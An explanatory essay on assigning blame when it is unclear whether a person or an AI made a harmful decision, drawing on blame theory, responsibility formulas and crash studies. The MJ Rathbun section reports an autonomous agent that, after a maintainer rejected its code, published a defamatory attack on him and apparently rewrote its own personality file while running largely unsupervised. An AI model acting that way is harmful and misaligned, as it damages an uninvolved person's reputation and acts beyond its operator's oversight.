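# How people assign blame when it is unclear whether a human or an AI made the decision

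## What blame is, and how an AI's part in a decision can be unclear

Companies and public agencies now have people and artificial intelligence (AI) systems make many decisions together. When such a decision harms someone, people ask who is to blame, and sometimes nobody can tell whether the person or the AI made it, or how much each contributed. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) begins with an invented case. A bank pairs a loan officer with an AI model, and an internal audit finds that the team has been turning down qualified applicants from a legally protected group. The officer insists that she followed the workflow, the vendor says the model only recommended outcomes, and the bank's compliance unit cannot find any single act behind the rejections, though all of them could be telling the truth.

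Besides the AI, four parties recur in such cases. The developer builds the system, the deployer offers it or runs it as a service, the operator sets it to work on a task, and the victim suffers the harm. At the bank, the vendor is the developer, the bank is the deployer and the loan officer is the operator. The roles are not always this clear. Microsoft, for instance, ran its Bing chatbot on a model from OpenAI. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), who cite this example, expect developers and deployers to settle their shares by contract. Researchers also use the word "user" for different parties. Nguyen and colleagues use it for the person who prompts the system, while Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2023), in *Blaming Humans and Machines*, use it for the firm or hospital that adopts the system, so a finding about "users" may concern a private person or a large organisation.

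### Cause, blame, liability and explanation

People say "responsible" when they mean at least four different things, and settling one of them rarely settles the others.

Cause is the easiest to establish. In *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023) deliberately use a broad test, under which a contribution counts as a cause if it was a necessary part of some set of conditions that together were enough to bring about the outcome. Suppose the model scored an applicant low and the officer confirmed the score. The score and the confirmation both pass the test, and the manager's decision to buy the system might too. Passing the test only makes someone a candidate for blame, and Porter and colleagues warn that people who overlook this can end up scapegoating whoever was closest to the machine. They also disagree with NHS England, which leads England's health service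 and has advised investigators of patient safety incidents to avoid the word "cause" because of its association with blame. They argue that nobody would understand how a harm came about without talk of causes.

Blaming someone means judging that they deserve criticism for the harm. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility*, most philosophical accounts of moral responsibility share three conditions: a causal connection to the outcome, knowledge of the possible consequences, and freedom to choose how to act. An officer who saw one application at a time might not meet the knowledge condition, even though her confirmations helped cause every rejection.

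Liability is a legal duty to pay or to accept a penalty, and it can change while the harm stays the same. Regulation B, the American rulebook on equal credit, used to recognise "disparate-impact" liability, which the National Consumer Law Center's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* (2026) defines as liability for practices that look neutral but hurt people in a protected group. In April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau removed it with effect from July 21, according to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026). If the bank's team rejected similar applicants in June and in August without meaning to discriminate, the Bureau's rules recognised this ground for liability only in June, but the loan officer hardly deserves more criticism for the June rejections. Claims of this type survive for home loans under the Fair Housing Act, according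 to LexBlog's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026), and Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) cautions that courts may not accept the Bureau's reading.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, separate culpability from accountability, which they define as a duty to give others the reasons for one's actions. They mention a doctor who uses an AI system and cannot tell a patient the reasons for her own diagnosis. Even if the diagnosis is correct and the doctor is blameless, she still owes the patient an explanation. Lenders have something similar in law, since Regulation B also shapes how they communicate refusals, according to *CFPB Final Rule on Credit Unchanged From Industry-Supported Proposal*, from the payments news site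 PYMNTS. A bank might fail to explain a refusal simply because no one there knows why the model scored people as it did.

### Unknown actor, unknown shares, nominal approval

An AI's involvement is unclear when nobody knows whether an AI or a person made a decision, or how much each contributed. This covers three different situations.

In some cases the actor is unknown. For example, the bank might also run an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by taking actions itself, from the same account the loan officer uses. If a rejection letter went out, the log would not show which of them had sent it. The stakes are high for the officer, because she may have done nothing at all.

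In other cases, the human and the AI both took part, but their shares are unknown. The lending team described by Nyilasy and colleagues is an example. Better records would help only up to a point, because a joint decision may have no exact split. Having more contributors makes it harder to work out each one's share. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci describe a partly automated car whose behaviour depends on its driver, its manufacturer, two software companies, data from other people's driving, and the agencies that set standards, regulate traffic and license drivers. Scholars call this the problem of many hands. It is older than AI and arises in large bureaucracies even without software.

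The remaining possibility is nominal approval, in which a person signed the decision but may have approved the AI's choice without exercising any judgment. Lima and colleagues collect examples from practice. Résumé-screening software rejects a first batch of applicants before any recruiter looks at them. When the software only ranks applicants, the recruiter may never get past the first few pages. Some tenant-screening products disqualify an applicant without giving the property manager the details needed to make an independent decision.

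People may still hold the signer partly responsible. *Allocating moral responsibility to multiple agents* (2020) separates the person who decides on a goal from the person who carries it out. It argues that the second person also attracts some responsibility, because they know what they are trying to accomplish and bring about the outcome directly. This argument only partly fits the loan officer, who knew she was rejecting an applicant but may not have known she was helping to reject a whole group.

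A case can also change category as evidence comes in. If it was unclear how much the loan officer and the AI each contributed to a decision, and the bank's logs then showed that the officer confirmed every score within two seconds, the case would start to look like nominal approval.

### The path model of blame

In *A Theory of Blame* (2014), psychologists Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe present a path model of how people get from noticing a harm to blaming someone for it. The model starts from the idea that blame needs grounds. People can be angry at the weather or call an act wrong without saying why, but someone who blames a person has to be able to say what that person did to deserve it. People establish these grounds by answering a series of questions, normally in order, because each question makes sense only after the previous one has been answered.

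The observer first notices an event that breaks a norm, and then asks whether an agent, meaning a person or a group, caused it. If no agent did, people may feel sad or angry but have nobody to blame. The agent must also be able to understand norms and adjust its behaviour to them. People excuse infants because infants lack this ability, and the requirement is an obvious difficulty for anyone who wants to blame software. The observer then asks whether the agent acted on purpose. If so, the observer considers the agent's reasons. A good justification reduces blame to very little, and a selfish or vengeful motive increases it. If the agent did not mean to cause the event, the observer asks whether the agent had a duty to prevent it, and then whether the agent could have foreseen it and had the means to stop it. Malle and colleagues hold that people blame someone for an unintended harm only when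 they see both the duty and the ability to prevent it.

In the lending team's case, the first step is easy, since qualified people from a protected group kept being denied loans. The question of cause has no clear answer, but it may not need one. Malle and colleagues think that even a modest causal role is enough to make people go on to consider intention, and the officer had some role in the story as told. Nothing suggests that she meant to discriminate, so the remaining questions are whether she had a duty to prevent the pattern and whether she could have. Treating applicants lawfully was part of her job. Whether she could have prevented the pattern depends on facts the story leaves out, such as whether she knew which group applicants belonged to, how many cases she saw, and whether she could overrule the model. The compliance unit had a similar duty and probably a better view of the totals.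 The vendor could perhaps have tested for such a pattern before selling the model. An observer goes through these steps separately for each party, so several of them can receive a good deal of blame.

If the officer had spotted the pattern in March and kept confirming scores to meet a target, most observers would probably treat the later rejections as deliberate and then consider her reasons.

Unclear involvement can interrupt this process at different points. When the actor is unknown, observers can't get past the question of who or what caused the harm. When approval is nominal, the cause is fairly clear, assuming that no rejection could go out without a signature, and the doubt is about whether the signer could have prevented the harm. Malle and colleagues treat each answer as a matter of probability, so people move on once it seems likely enough that, for example, the officer caused the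 rejections. They also allow for shortcuts, in which people rely on assumptions about a person or role before they have any evidence. Someone who assumes that software only follows instructions will quickly blame the lending team, while someone who distrusts algorithms may reach the opposite verdict just as quickly.

The evidence for the order of the questions is fairly good. Guglielmo and Malle gave people short descriptions of bad events and let them ask whatever they wanted. People mostly asked about cause first, about intention once they knew an agent was involved, and about reasons once they knew the act was deliberate. For unintended events, they often asked whether anyone could have prevented them, but they also asked for background details. The order held when participants had only two seconds to accept or refuse each piece of information. In a separate experiment, Monroe and Malle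 told participants that "Eric broke Monica's arm", which most people take for an accident, and then gave some of them his reasons for doing it. These participants took longer to revise their blame than those who learned whether he could have prevented it, as one would expect if they had to reconsider whether the act was intentional.

In *Blame, Cause, and Counterfactuals*, a reply to the theory, Spellman argues that blame and causal reasoning may influence each other. On that view, an observer already inclined to blame the loan officer may come to think she contributed more, especially when causal facts are missing.

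Nguyen and colleagues have since tested the path model on harms involving generative AI. Their participants, acting as mock jurors, answered yes-or-no questions about each party's causal part, duty and ability, then divided the fault in percentages. With the AI excluded, a party higher on the path received at least as much fault as a lower one in 84% of pairs, compared with about 58% if the same shares had been assigned at random. The model was much worse at predicting equal blame. Parties with identical answers received shares within ten percentage points of each other in only 37% of pairs, compared with 27% at random. The model seems to predict who gets more blame fairly well, but is weak at predicting how much.

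### How researchers measure blame

Much of the evidence on blame and AI comes from vignette experiments, in which people read a short invented case and rate the parties in it. Researchers write several versions that differ in one detail, such as whether the loan officer's teammate is an AI or a colleague, and assign readers to them at random. If the ratings differ, that detail is the likely reason. These experiments are less realistic than actual decisions because readers have nothing to lose. Nyilasy and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments record what people say about responsibility, not whether they would report an error, apologise or accept a sanction.

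The scale researchers choose affects what they can find. In Lima and colleagues' first study, 209 people read about Taylor, a software developer whose job application an AI system had rejected. They separately rated how much blame the AI, its developer and the hiring firm deserved, from 0 to 6. When the AI gave Taylor's gender as the reason, participants blamed the developer and the firm more, but their blame of the AI did not change significantly. A scale with a fixed total could not have shown this, because the AI's share would have had to fall. Participants also rated how far each party had a duty to make sure that the decision was correct, and the average ratings were 2.66 for the AI, 4.10 for the developer and 4.03 for the firm. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) divides the judgment further, into ratings of causality, blame, foreseeability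 and what would have happened otherwise.

Nyilasy and colleagues used a slider from 0 to 100, with the human at one end and the teammate at the other. The jury-style percentages that Nguyen and colleagues collected also have a fixed total, spread over more parties. Such scales make people choose, which is useful for studying how they divide blame, but they don't measure how much blame people assign in total. A reader who finds the officer and the model both badly at fault will put the slider at 50, and so will one who thinks neither did much wrong. A higher score for the human can mean more blame for the human or less for the machine.

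The wording of the question also matters. Lima and colleagues asked about "blame" and let participants decide what it meant. The slider question used the word "responsible", which Malle and colleagues leave out of their model because it conflates cause, duty, intention and blame. They cite studies in which ratings of responsibility depended less than ratings of blame on whether someone acted on purpose, could have foreseen the harm or had a good justification. A participant who moves the slider towards the loan officer may think that she deserves criticism, or only that the loans were her job.

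## What a fair division of blame would be when the source is unknown

Misattribution means giving a party more or less blame than its conduct and the available evidence support, so identifying it requires some idea of where the blame belonged. The path model is a rough guide when investigators know who did what, but a standard for cases where they don't know must also include a way to handle that uncertainty.

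### Degrees of responsibility and blame

In *Responsibility and Blame*, the computer scientists Chockler and Halpern (2004) proposed a way to quantify responsibility and blame. They start from the fact that most definitions of cause are all-or-nothing. Under the definition they use, each of the eleven voters in an 11–0 election is a cause of the victory, and so is each of the six winning voters in a 6–5 election. Yet a vote in the close election seems to matter more.

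Their degree of responsibility reflects this difference. It equals 1/(k+1), where k is the fewest other changes needed before the act becomes decisive, meaning that the outcome would have been different without it. In the 6–5 election, every winning vote is already decisive, so k is 0 and each winning voter has a responsibility of 1. In the 11–0 election, five other people would have to switch sides first, so each voter has a responsibility of 1/6. An act that did not cause the outcome scores 0. The scores don't have to add up to a fixed total, so one person's high score doesn't lower anyone else's.

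The degree of blame depends on what the person knew. It is the expected degree of responsibility, meaning the average across the situations the person thought possible before acting, weighted by the probability they gave each one.

Chockler and Halpern illustrate this with a firing squad. Ten excellent marksmen shoot at a prisoner, who dies. One rifle holds a live bullet and the rest hold blanks, and none of the men knows which rifle is live. The man with the live bullet has a responsibility of 1, and the other nine have 0. But each of the ten sees a one-in-ten chance that his own shot will kill, so each has a degree of blame of (1/10 × 1) + (9/10 × 0), or 1/10. If the man with the live bullet had been certain that he had a blank, his responsibility would still be 1, but his degree of blame would be 0.

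That result may look too lenient. Chockler and Halpern discuss a doctor whose drug kills a patient with high blood pressure. If the doctor had no idea the drug was dangerous for such patients, his degree of blame is 0. A lawyer could reply that the danger was well documented and he should have checked. Judged by what he should have known, his blame is high. The formula works with either what he knew or what he should have known, so someone has to argue for which one to use.

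An observer looking back at an AI incident is unsure who acted, whereas the marksmen were unsure what their shots would do. Putting the observer's odds into the formula therefore adapts Chockler and Halpern's measure, which they define by what the person knew before acting. They come close to this use in one example. Joe sprays insecticide on his cornfield, which raises the chance that a neighbour catches a cold from 20% to 30%, and a cold costs $300. Once his neighbour Glenn has a cold, there is a one-in-three chance that the spraying caused it, so they put Joe's blame at 1/3 and the damage at $100. They also warn that their measures leave out a person's intentions and other options, both of which matter for moral judgment. Anyone who uses the arithmetic for moral blame has to consider those separately.

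### The MJ Rathbun case

Scott Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib, a Python charting library downloaded about 130 million times a month, as a volunteer. The project accepts new code only if a human who understands the change takes part. In February 2026, a GitHub account called crabby-rathbun proposed a change that would make matplotlib slightly faster. According to Willison's *12th February 2026* (2026), the account was responding to a task labelled "Good first issue", and its profile carried the crustacean emoji typical of OpenClaw, free software for running AI agents. Shambaugh closed the proposal. He later explained that he had written up the task so that beginners could learn from it, and the maintainers eventually decided that the improvement was too fragile to be worth making.

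The account, which called itself MJ Rathbun, replied with a link to a blog post of about 1,100 words that attacked Shambaugh by name. The post accused him of prejudice against AI contributors and attributed his decision to insecurity and a wish to protect his "little fiefdom". Shambaugh (2026) reports in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that the post drew on his past code and on personal information from the web, and that it presented invented details as fact. The account later apologised but kept proposing changes to other projects. In about a quarter of the online comments Shambaugh saw, people sided with the agent, generally when they had followed a link straight to its blog.

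The technology site Ars Technica then covered the story using quotations that an AI had made up and attributed to Shambaugh. Its reporter apologised, and Shambaugh thought the system had worked in that instance because readers knew whom to criticise, which they did not with MJ Rathbun. Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026), in *No One to Blame*, later checked OpenClaw against 20 conditions under which they think nobody can be held to account. They found 17 of them, including that the agent was the only actor anybody could identify.

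Six days after the attack, the person running the agent came forward anonymously. In the statement that Shambaugh published, the operator described a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. The agent ran on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts, and the operator switched between models from several companies so that none of them could see everything it did. The operator had told it to find bugs, propose fixes and blog about its work. When it reported a comment from a maintainer, the operator usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it beforehand. After the agent reported negative feedback, the operator told it only to act more professionally. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* also quotes the operator as apologizing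 "if this 'experiment' personally harmed you".

The operator also shared the agent's SOUL.md, the plain-text file that sets an OpenClaw agent's personality. The file described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and contained instructions not to stand down and to champion free speech. It also included the line "Don't be an asshole."

The operator was still anonymous and the agent was offline when Shambaugh gave an interview on March 9 (Weiss, 2026, *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution*). Shambaugh said that finding the operator would take subpoenas to GitHub and then probably to Google. He had called the post defamatory in February, but in the interview he said he did not consider it libellous.

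### Three explanations and their odds

After the operator's statement, Shambaugh set out three explanations and gave each one odds.

Shambaugh put 75% on the agent having acted alone, without the operator instructing it or reviewing or approving the post. The account was active day and night for 59 hours, and the attack came eight hours in. The research and the long posts appeared too quickly for a person to have produced them by hand. The posts read like AI writing, while the operator's statement had spelling mistakes and a distinct style. The agent apologised and attacked nobody else, which would be unusual for a troll, and the post stayed up after the apology, as if nobody was monitoring the account. This is good evidence that software was running the account, but weaker evidence that the operator never told it to attack. In the March interview, Shambaugh accepted that somebody could have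 been directing the agent for part of the time.

He saw a range of possibilities within the 75%. At one end, the operator wrote a combative personality file, and the attack was a predictable result of carelessness. At the other, the agent gradually rewrote the file on its own, which OpenClaw's default settings encourage. The misspelt lines look human and others look machine-written, so he guessed that what happened was somewhere in between.

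Shambaugh estimated a 20% chance that the operator directed or knowingly approved the attack. The operator is anonymous, nobody can verify their statement, and the personality file could be made up. The only activity logs are the public ones from GitHub. The operator could have sent the agent messages at any time during the 59 hours, and might have wanted attention or a laugh. Someone also launched a RATHBUN cryptocurrency within two hours of the story taking off, though Shambaugh thought outsiders were more likely to be responsible.

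The last 5% went to a person posing as an AI. Shambaugh pointed out that no agent was known to have done this before, and cited a Tsinghua University study as estimating that humans masquerading as bots produced 54% of the activity on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. But the study, *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026), used the timing of posts to class 54.8% of active agents as human-influenced and 15.3% as autonomous. A person who steers an agent is not pretending to be one, so the figure supports the 20% explanation at least as well as the 5% one. Shambaugh also noticed this ambiguity.

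These odds are one man's estimates, and he was the target of the attack. They also rely on the account of an anonymous operator who had a strong incentive to play down their own part. They are still unusually useful, because people who judge such incidents rarely write down how sure they are.

### What the odds imply for the operator

To turn the odds into blame, someone has to decide how responsible the operator would be under each explanation. Suppose the operator's responsibility is 0.5 if the agent acted alone, and 1 if the operator directed the attack or wrote it personally.

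| What happened | Shambaugh's odds | Operator's responsibility (stipulated) | Odds × responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent acted alone | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.375 |
| The operator directed it | 0.20 | 1 | 0.200 |
| A human posed as an AI | 0.05 | 1 | 0.050 |
| Operator's expected blame | | | 0.625 |

The operator ends up with well over half of the maximum, although the agent probably acted alone.

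The result depends heavily on the 0.5, which is a moral judgment that carelessly letting an agent do this is about half as bad as doing it on purpose. Chockler and Halpern's formula, 1/(k+1), would give 1 instead, because setting up the agent was decisive by itself. Without the operator there would have been no agent and no post. The operator's total would then be 1 whatever the odds. If r replaces the 0.5, the operator's expected blame is 0.25 + 0.75r. Someone who thinks an operator bears no blame for what an unsupervised agent does would set r at 0, which gives 0.25. An r of 0.2 gives 0.40, and an r of 0.8 gives 0.85. The total exceeds one half when r is above a third.

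Using Shambaugh's range, a person might assign 0.7 of the blame to an operator who wrote the combative file and 0.3 to one whose agent rewrote it unnoticed. If they consider the two cases equally likely, the average is 0.5.

The exact odds have a modest effect on the operator's blame. With r at 0.5, raising the chance that the agent acted alone from 75% to 90% only lowers that blame from 0.625 to 0.55. Moving probability between a directed attack and a human impostor doesn't change it, since the person behind the account is fully responsible in both cases. An operator who ordered the attack did something much worse than one who failed to watch the agent. Shambaugh's claim that the exact degree of autonomy doesn't change what the incident means for most people is therefore only partly right about blame, though it may be right about the danger to the next target.

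The missing 0.375 does not pass to the agent, because degrees of responsibility do not have to add up to 1. The developers of OpenClaw and the companies behind the models would each need a separate calculation. So would the agent, if it can deserve blame at all.

### Probability shares and proof thresholds

The calculation above spreads blame in proportion to probability. The main alternative is a threshold, such as "more likely than not". Under that rule, people treat an accusation as true if its probability is above 50% and otherwise drop it.

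On Shambaugh's odds, there is a 25% probability that the operator directed or wrote the attack. Sharing by probability gives the operator a blame of 0.25 on this charge, and the threshold gives none. If these odds are accurate, then across 100 incidents with the same evidence, the operator deserves a blame of 1 in the 25 where they directed or wrote the attack and none in the other 75.

| Rule | Blame for each of the 25 who did it | Blame for each of the 75 who did not | Total blame given (25 deserved) | Total blame misplaced |
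|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share by probability | 0.25 | 0.25 | 25 | 37.5 |
| More likely than not | 0 | 0 | 0 | 25 |

Sharing assigns the right amount of blame in total but the wrong amount in each case. The threshold rule gets 75 cases exactly right and lets 25 guilty operators off completely. It misplaces less blame overall, but its mistakes are larger and all go in the same direction. At a probability of 60%, it would blame all 100 operators in full, including 40 who had not made the decision. Anyone who thinks that one large injustice is worse than several small ones has a reason to prefer sharing. If each error is squared, for instance, the errors add up to 18.75 under sharing and 25 under the threshold rule.

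Thresholds also fail badly when the same doubt comes up repeatedly. Suppose Joe's cornfield has 100 neighbours. Thirty of them catch colds, and the spraying caused ten of those colds. No neighbour can show that Joe was more likely than not to blame, so under a threshold he never pays. Under sharing he pays $100 for each of the thirty colds, or $3,000, which is what the ten colds he caused cost. An operator who stays anonymous and keeps no private logs could benefit from a threshold in the same way, unless investigators find better ways to trace who acted or the law presumes that the operator is answerable.

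### Blaming someone for a probability

A person can pay a third of a bill, but it is less clear that anyone can deserve a quarter of the blame for ordering an attack, since they either ordered it or did not.

Buchak, in *Belief, Credence, and Norms*, develops this objection by comparing two court cases. In one, a blue bus hits a car at night, and the only evidence of whose bus it was is that the Blue Bus Company operates 80% of the blue buses in the city. Most courts would not find against the company. In the other, two companies run equal numbers of green buses, and an eyewitness who is wrong 25% of the time identifies the bus as the Green Bus Company's. Buchak suggests that the car's driver could win this case, although the probability that the company was responsible is only 75%. She concludes that holding someone responsible requires believing that they did it, and that a high probability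 does not always justify that belief. The comparison counts against simple thresholds as well as against sharing, since 80% is well above 50%.

Resentment seems to work the same way. In *Statistical Resentment*, Enoch and Spectre imagine a workplace where almost everyone speaks ill of colleagues behind their backs. Resenting one colleague based on that statistic seems ridiculous, though a reliable witness's account would be reason enough. They find no single explanation for this difference. The problem can't be statistics in general, for example, because doctors rightly rely on them for diagnosis. The intuition is still strong, and it counts against using Li's Moltbook percentages to blame any one operator.

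The objection is weaker against MJ Rathbun's operator than it first appears, because people can be blamed for setting up an agent and leaving it unsupervised. If the operator's statement is true, this person gave software its own blog, let it rewrite its own personality file, told it not to ask before replying to people, and did not review the attack before it was published. If the statement is false because the operator ordered or wrote the attack, the operator's conduct was worse. Under each of Shambaugh's explanations, the person behind the account did something open to criticism, so observers can blame them for at least carelessness without knowing which explanation is right. With r at 0.5, that accounts for 0.5 of the 0.625. The remaining 0.125 reflects the 25% chance that the operator deserved another 0.5, and is the only part that rests on a mere probability. Someone persuaded by Buchak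 can drop the 0.125 and still assign the 0.5.

How careless the operator was is debatable. In their favour, the personality file was mild, OpenClaw had been out for about two weeks, and Shambaugh knew of no earlier attack of this kind. An operator who honestly saw almost no chance of such an attack has a degree of blame close to 0 for starting the agent, unless they should have known better. Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024), in *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*, favour judging parties by what they should have known. They consider systems that decide alone when confident and otherwise ask a human. If the system fails to ask and a human would have avoided the mistake, they assign responsibility to both the AI and whoever designed the mechanism for asking. By that reasoning, "dont ask me" counts heavily against the operator. So does keeping the agent running for the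 following week, after it had reported the negative feedback. Ignorance is a much weaker excuse for those days than for the first one.

This reply does not work in every case of unclear involvement. A blame of 1/10 each seems reasonable for the ten marksmen because they all chose to fire, knowing the risk. If one of ten bystanders had shot the prisoner while the other nine stood still, an observer who could not tell them apart would also give each a 1/10 probability of being the shooter, but nine of them would have done nothing wrong. MJ Rathbun's operator is like a marksman, but the loan officer who shares an account with her bank's AI agent may only be a bystander. If the agent sent the rejection letter, she did nothing, and a 50% chance that she sent it is no reason to give her half the blame. The bank is answerable for letting a person and an AI agent act under one name, whichever of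 them sent the letter.

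## The view that the nearest person takes the blame

One influential view of automated accidents holds that blame tends to fall on the person nearest to them, even when that person had little control over what happened. For example, people could easily blame a loan officer who shares an account with an AI agent, even if she did nothing wrong. Her name is on the account, and an angry applicant can find her more easily than the vendor who built the system.

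### Moral crumple zones

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Elish (2019) named this pattern after the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone is a person who takes the blame when an automated system they barely controlled fails. Unlike the car part, it protects the technology at the expense of the person closest to it. Elish thinks this can happen deliberately or by accident.

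Her argument begins with how designers divide work between people and software. They give routine control to software, which often handles it more safely, and keep a person on hand for situations the software cannot manage. The software does most of the work, but the person is still in charge under the rules. In American aviation, a federal regulation makes the pilot in command "directly responsible" for the aircraft and the "final authority" on how it operates. The regulation has stayed the same for decades while autopilots took over most of the flying, and courts have consistently upheld it.

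Certification also shifts blame to the nearest person. Regulators count an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take control. If the handover then goes wrong, the software has still met its standard, which leaves only the pilot to blame. Yet people are bad at such handovers, because their attention drifts when they only monitor a system and their skills fade when they rarely use them.

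The person's part in the decision can also be very small. In 2015, Tesla proposed that drivers approve each lane change in self-driving mode by clicking the turn signal. A driver who clicks out of habit approves the lane change in name only, but the click makes it look like the driver's own decision.

Elish's main example from aviation is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 on its way from Brazil to France, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, and the autopilot could not work without them. The plane switched to a mode that gave the pilots primary control and removed the protection that normally prevents a stall. One of the junior pilots pulled the nose up and kept pulling after the stall warning sounded, although recovering from a stall requires pointing the nose down.

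The cockpit's design made this mistake harder to correct. The other pilot pushed the nose down, but the controls gave neither pilot any physical sign of what the other was doing. When the plane's angle became extreme, the computer treated the reading as invalid and the stall warning stopped. Each time a pilot lowered the nose, which was the right action, the reading became valid again and the warning returned. The plane hit the water four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze.

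French investigators concluded that the crew's responses ultimately led to the crash, but they also cited training and the feedback the pilots got from the plane. American headlines focused on the pilots. Elish quotes a CNN report that mentioned only in its second half that Airbus knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors, though not yet on this plane. Both junior pilots had spent most of their flying hours in Airbuses, which pilots monitor more than they fly.

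Elish interprets the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant similarly. The operators shut off pumps that would have cooled the reactor because they thought too much water was flowing. But the control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generator, and the tank they used to estimate that level stayed full throughout. A presidential commission found systemic problems at the plant but still wrote that the accident would have been minor "except for human failures".

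Some operators avoid this blame. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents. When a technician quickly typed a particular incorrect sequence of commands, the machine released radiation but displayed an error suggesting that it had not, so the technician gave another dose. Patients sued the manufacturer, and a *New York Times* headline referred to a "computer mistake". Elish points out that the public learned of the accidents almost two years after the first overdose, after months of inquiries had found the manufacturer at fault. The technicians also had no way to notice the problem unless patients reported pain. She suggests that a moral crumple zone is more likely when an accident is sudden and public and people must explain it before investigators have finished.

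Elish chose these cases to illustrate her argument, so they show how the process could work but not how common it is. Work in safety engineering supports part of her argument. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) argue that accidents can happen when every component works as its designers specified, and that investigators should generally assume operators did their best with the information they had. For example, nobody told Boeing 737 MAX-8 pilots about important differences in how a new subsystem worked, and a series of fatal accidents followed. This is a good reason to distrust any explanation that stops at "operator error" or at the software.

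### The Tempe crash

On March 18, 2018, a test car running Uber's self-driving software killed a pedestrian who was walking her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver at the wheel was supposed to monitor the car and take over in an emergency, but video from inside the car showed her looking down until just before the impact. The day after the crash, the local police chief told a newspaper that Uber would probably not be at fault, but that she would not rule out charges against the driver.

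Evidence about the software came two months after the crash, when the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, published a preliminary report. According to Elish, the report described two software failures. The system had not recognised the pedestrian as a person, and the Volvo's own automatic braking was switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. With that braking on, the car would probably have stopped in time.

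The NTSB concluded in its final 2019 report that the probable cause was the driver's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. It also criticised Uber for inadequate safety procedures and weak supervision of its drivers. Other factors it listed were Arizona's poor oversight of testing and the pedestrian's decision to cross outside a crosswalk. A county prosecutor had already decided not to charge Uber. Prosecutors charged the driver with negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment in 2023, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

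The criminal case ended much as Elish had feared. Investigators faulted several parties, but only the person nearest to the machine got a criminal record. It is harder to say whether that was unfair to her, because she looked at her phone when she had a clear duty to watch the road.

### Crashes with two drivers

The press also focused on the driver after a fatal Tesla crash in May 2016, when neither the car's Autopilot nor the man at the wheel braked for a truck. Reports spread that he had been watching a Harry Potter film, but further investigation turned up no evidence of this. Awad and Levine (2020) describe both crashes in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*. They wanted to know whether people generally judge such crashes this way or only the press does.

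One study used hypothetical cars with two drivers. The main driver steers, and the standby driver monitors the main driver and corrects any mistakes. Either can be a person or a machine. Tesla's Autopilot is like a machine driver with a human on standby, while Toyota's Guardian is like a human driver with a machine on standby.

In each story, the car kills a pedestrian in one of two ways. In a "bad intervention", the main driver is on a safe course and the standby driver steers into the pedestrian, so only the standby driver makes a mistake. In a "missed intervention", the main driver heads towards the pedestrian and the standby driver does nothing, so both make a mistake. Participants rated how blameworthy each driver was and how much each had caused the death, on 100-point scales.

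When only one driver made a mistake, participants blamed that driver much more, by about 64 points in the first study. Whether that driver was a person or a machine made no reliable difference. When both made a mistake, participants blamed the human more in all five studies.

| Study | What participants read | People analysed | Extra points for the human when both erred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Short description of a crash | 786 | 16.9 |
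| 2 | The same, with single-driver cars for comparison | 382 | 17.5 |
| 3 | A choice between hitting one pedestrian and hitting five | 389 | 3.6 |
| 4 | Realistic newspaper article | 375 | 10.7 |
| 5 | Realistic newspaper article, nationally representative US sample | 2,000 | 2.6 |

The effect is consistent in direction but varies in size. The fifth study repeated the fourth with a more representative group of Americans, and the gap fell from 10.7 points out of 100 to only 2.6. People blamed the human more in 33 of the 40 demographic groups examined, so the effect probably isn't an accident of who took part. The first three studies also combined the answers about blame with those about cause, so their figures don't measure blame alone.

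*Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2018), an earlier version of the paper, reports the average ratings behind the gap. In its first study, the gap came mostly from lower ratings for the machine when it shared the car with a human. When two humans shared a car and both failed, each got about 74 points. A human who shared the car with a machine got nearly the same rating, 73 to 78. The machine got about 68 in a car with two machine drivers, but only 53 to 57 when the other driver was human.

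The second study shows the same pattern when drivers who had a partner are compared with drivers who had none. A human driving alone got 76 points, and a human sharing the driving with a machine got 70 to 73. A machine driving alone also got 76, but a machine sharing the driving with a human got only 49 to 60.

In these stories, people blamed the machine less when it had a human partner, but they did not blame the human more when the partner was a machine. The second study's "machine" ratings combine ratings of the car with ratings of the company that made it, so the company seems to benefit too. This fits Elish's claim that a moral crumple zone protects the technology, but it gives little support to the idea that the operator absorbs the blame the machine escapes. Awad and Levine worry that juries would be too lenient towards manufacturers in such cases and suggest that federal safety rules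 may be needed to keep up the pressure for better designs.

The standby drivers in these experiments could all have prevented the death, but a real driver who has been watching a car drive itself may be much less able to react. In *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes that they cannot reasonably avoid* (2022), a study in *Scientific Reports*, participants read about a crash in which automation had reduced the driver's ability to avoid it, in some versions because the driver's mind had wandered. They recognised that the driver was less aware and less able to intervene, but still primarily blamed the driver. The researchers had expected participants to hold drivers less responsible when they were less able to avoid the crash.

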